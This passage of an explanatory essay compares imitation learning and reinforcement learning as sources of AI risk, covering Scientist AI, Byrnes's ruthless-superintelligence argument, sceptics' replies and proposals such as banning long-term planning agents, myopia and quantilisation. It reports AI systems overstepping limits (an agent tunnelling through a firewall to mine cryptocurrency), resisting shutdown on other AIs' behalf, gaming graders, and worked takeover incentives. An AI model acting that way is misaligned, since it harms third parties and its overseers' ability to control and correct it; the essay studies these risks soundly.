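LawZero gives the example of a December 2025 preprint in which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security staff noticed this before the researchers did. No one was testing the agent for misbehaviour, so the incident is good evidence that agents can do things their developers never intended. It does not show whether pretraining or RL was responsible.

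Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, was surprised that Bengio gave pretraining so much weight when companies were working so hard to make models pursue explicit goals. Bengio was worried about both, and cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. It is hard to see how this would help a model earn reward, but people often protect others like themselves, so the models may have learned the behaviour from human writing. The view that models simulate characters leads to the same explanation.

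*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, sets out an alternative called Scientist AI, which Bengio and others first proposed in 2025. The paper, which Cohen co-wrote, warns that imitating people plausibly leads a model to imitate their drives. This is consistent with his claim that imitators are probably existentially safe, because an inherited wish to survive can cause serious harm without causing extinction.

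Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas a base model estimates what someone would write next. It would train on much the same data, but most sentences would be labelled as communication acts, meaning that somebody said them. A much smaller set, such as proved theorems and some scientific measurements, would be labelled as facts. The model would learn to find the unstated facts that best explain all the data. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the best explanation would be that they hold a false belief, since a flat Earth would conflict with the rest of the evidence. Developers could then use the label for facts to ask about the shape of the Earth, and the answer would not depend on what people tend to say.

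Bengio and colleagues want the training of Scientist AI's predictor to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of its answers must never influence how developers train it. Such a predictor would have no preference about what its answers lead to. Ordinary pretraining on a fixed set of documents also lacks feedback from consequences, but a base model has to reproduce what a schemer would write next, while Scientist AI only has to judge whether the schemer's statements are true.

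A predictor of this kind could check other agents' proposed actions and block those it predicts are likely to cause harm. But it would also be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list many possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan is to build an agent from the predictor, with safety included among its goals.

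A program that chooses actions by a predictor's ratings would tend to choose actions that the predictor has wrongly rated highly. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe and very useful. A program that considers a million harmful actions would find about 100 of these, and would choose them over ordinary safe actions because they are rated as more useful. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject a question when the answer is unreliable. This will work only if the estimates flag most of the predictor's dangerous mistakes. LawZero has mathematical arguments about an ideal predictor, but experiments are needed to show whether a real network would come close enough to it.

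### When ability comes from consequences

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed to learn as the brain does, distinguishes imitation from RL much as Cohen does but is far less hopeful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) begins by asking how any AI could start a successful company or invent a new science. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, the AI must either imitate skilled people or have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second consequentialism.

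According to Byrnes, reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are ruthless by default because they look for whatever actions score highest. If the objective is a happy user, the highest-scoring action might be to drug the user. If the system is penalised for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says language models are not ruthless because they get almost all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless either.

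Byrnes still expects superintelligence to be ruthless. If language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and somebody will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If somebody does find a way to take language models that far, the method will involve making them consequentialists. Byrnes thinks the first path is more likely but expects much the same result from both.

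To explain why imitation is not enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in that position would invent new sciences, as our ancestors did. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. Byrnes thinks only testing ideas by their results would work. Over the centuries, a growing share of what the models knew would come from this testing rather than from human text.

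A commenter replied that people also learn from results without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. A language model might acquire something similar by imitation and keep it while it learned. Byrnes agrees that social instincts keep humans from being ruthless but says nobody yet knows how to build them into an AI.

The argument relies on a disputed claim about where today's abilities come from. Byrnes supports it partly with the finding by Yue and colleagues that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. Byrnes's post appeared in February 2026, before AI systems produced proofs that went well beyond anything in their training text. Those proofs make the second path look more likely than Byrnes thought, at least in fields where a computer can check the work. They don't settle the question of ruthlessness, because looking for a proof gives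 an agent little reason to deceive anyone, and no experiment has separated the effect of RL from that of running thousands of agents at once.

In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Nadav Brandes accepts RLHF that makes a model more helpful and software that combines many calls to an ordinary language model. But Brandes worries about RL that makes the underlying model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Such training encourages the model to plan ahead and removes the pull towards human-level ability that imitation provides. It also makes written reasoning less trustworthy, because the model earns reward for any text that leads to the right answer.

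Given two equally capable systems, one commenter preferred a weaker text generator that RL has taught to reason in writing over a stronger one that does all its reasoning internally, because people can at least read the written reasoning. Brandes replied that the comparison should not take the level of capability for granted, since the first priority is to avoid reaching a dangerous one. Another commenter pointed out that any sufficiently capable model becomes an agent when a prompt tells it to keep pursuing a goal with certain tools. This is a problem for Brandes's distinction. Forgoing RL would slow capability growth, but combining calls to an ordinary model can already create a system that chooses actions for their results.

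### The sceptics' reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, responded with a statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but objected to its talk of powerful digital minds. The harms they considered urgent were worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

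Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended this criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They treat predictions of doom and promises of utopia as two versions of the same hype, since both present the technology as inevitable and enormously powerful, and both draw attention away from the people who choose to build and sell it.

This is a fair criticism of how some companies talk about risk. A firm that warns of extinction while racing to build the technology is making a choice, and calling the outcome inevitable hides that. The demand for accountability makes sense whether or not models have goals. But when an agent damages a third party's computers, the victims need to know how to stop it as well as whom to sue. Even if they accept that the system understands nothing, they still don't know whether it will keep looking for another way in.

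A more technical objection is that the argument about the box and the camera assumes an agent that plans for reward. Turner challenges this assumption directly by arguing that training on reward need not produce a desire for reward. The objection has less force against Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, which requires only a long-term goal, such as winning at chess. Both arguments would apply much less to a model that is mostly a collection of habits. The experiments on o3 suggest that what the model expected the grader to favour influenced it more as RL went on, which makes the assumption of planning for reward more plausible than it was in 2022. The experiments did not test whether the model planned for reward over a long period.

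Forbes Australia's November 2026 report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Recent experiments and incidents support the claim about gaming. A takeover would also require models to apply the same tendency to much larger aims and to be able to overcome resistance, and the evidence on gaming does not show how soon that could happen.

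### What each position would restrict

The most direct proposal is to ban the dangerous kind of agent. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on long-term planning agents (LTPAs), a wider category than RL agents, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this if the agent is sufficiently capable. Their central rule is that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Cohen and Hutter add that regulators can treat imitators differently, and that heavy rules for safer systems might delay more important rules.

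This would give up some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as agents that run a business or a research programme for months. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as long-term planning when ordinary software can join many short tasks into a long one.

Developers could instead make agents myopic, which means that they care only about rewards in the near future. One method is to give each reward less weight the later it comes. If γ is a number between 0 and 1, the agent maximises

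r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 per step by working honestly, or spend 50 steps earning nothing while it takes control and then earn 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of γ, taking control is worth more if γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.986. Honest work is worth nearly 100 times as much as taking control when γ = 0.9, but only a little over half as much when γ = 0.999.

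Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent concerned only with the next hour would probably be safe, but that it might break the clock so that the hour never ended. A stricter version puts the agent and a human operator in a sealed room. The agent can only display text, and its rewards stop when the operator leaves. It could still learn from every earlier session, because learning from past sessions doesn't require planning beyond the current one. It might deceive or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room. The drawback is that people would have to understand and carry out every useful idea themselves.

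Rewarding a model only for short-term results does not guarantee that it will learn only short-term goals. A language model trained on one-hour tasks could acquire a longer-term goal, perhaps because pursuing that goal also produced good results within the hour. Myopia is therefore most reliable in an agent that explicitly calculates its expected reward over a fixed period, which language models do not usually do.

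Cohen prefers that developers use only imitation. This would give up most of the superhuman ability that RL can provide, although imitators can sometimes outperform the people they learn from. A compromise is quantilisation, in which an agent imitates a person but chooses only from the best-scoring fraction q of what that person might do. Any action is then at most 1/q times as likely as it would be for the person. If q is 0.01, an action that the person would take once in a million cases happens at most once in 10,000.

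Cohen thinks that even a q of one in a trillion could be useful and safe if the imitation were exact. But a real imitator is uncertain, and might give a one-in-a-million chance to something no person would ever do. Multiplying that chance by a trillion removes the protection entirely and makes the agent an ordinary optimiser. Cohen and colleagues identified a similar weakness in RL with their theorem about KL penalties.

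| Proposal | Ability it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid capable long-term planning agents | Independent work over months or years | Software can link short tasks into long ones |
| Make agents myopic | Work that pays off only later | A model may learn longer-term goals anyway |
| Use imitation only | Most abilities that go well beyond people's | Tools and selection can still make the system dangerous |
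| Quantilise | The highest-scoring strategies | The imitation has to be very accurate |
| Build a predictor without goals | Independent action, unless developers add it | A search for good actions also finds the predictor's mistakes |
| Use RLHF but no RL for capability | Much recent progress on hard problems | Prompts and tools can still create agents |

All these restrictions would cost companies money, since customers want systems that do the work for them. One commenter on Brandes agreed with the argument but put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about zero. Assuming that developers will keep using RL, the commenter preferred to work on making agents follow instructions as people intend them.
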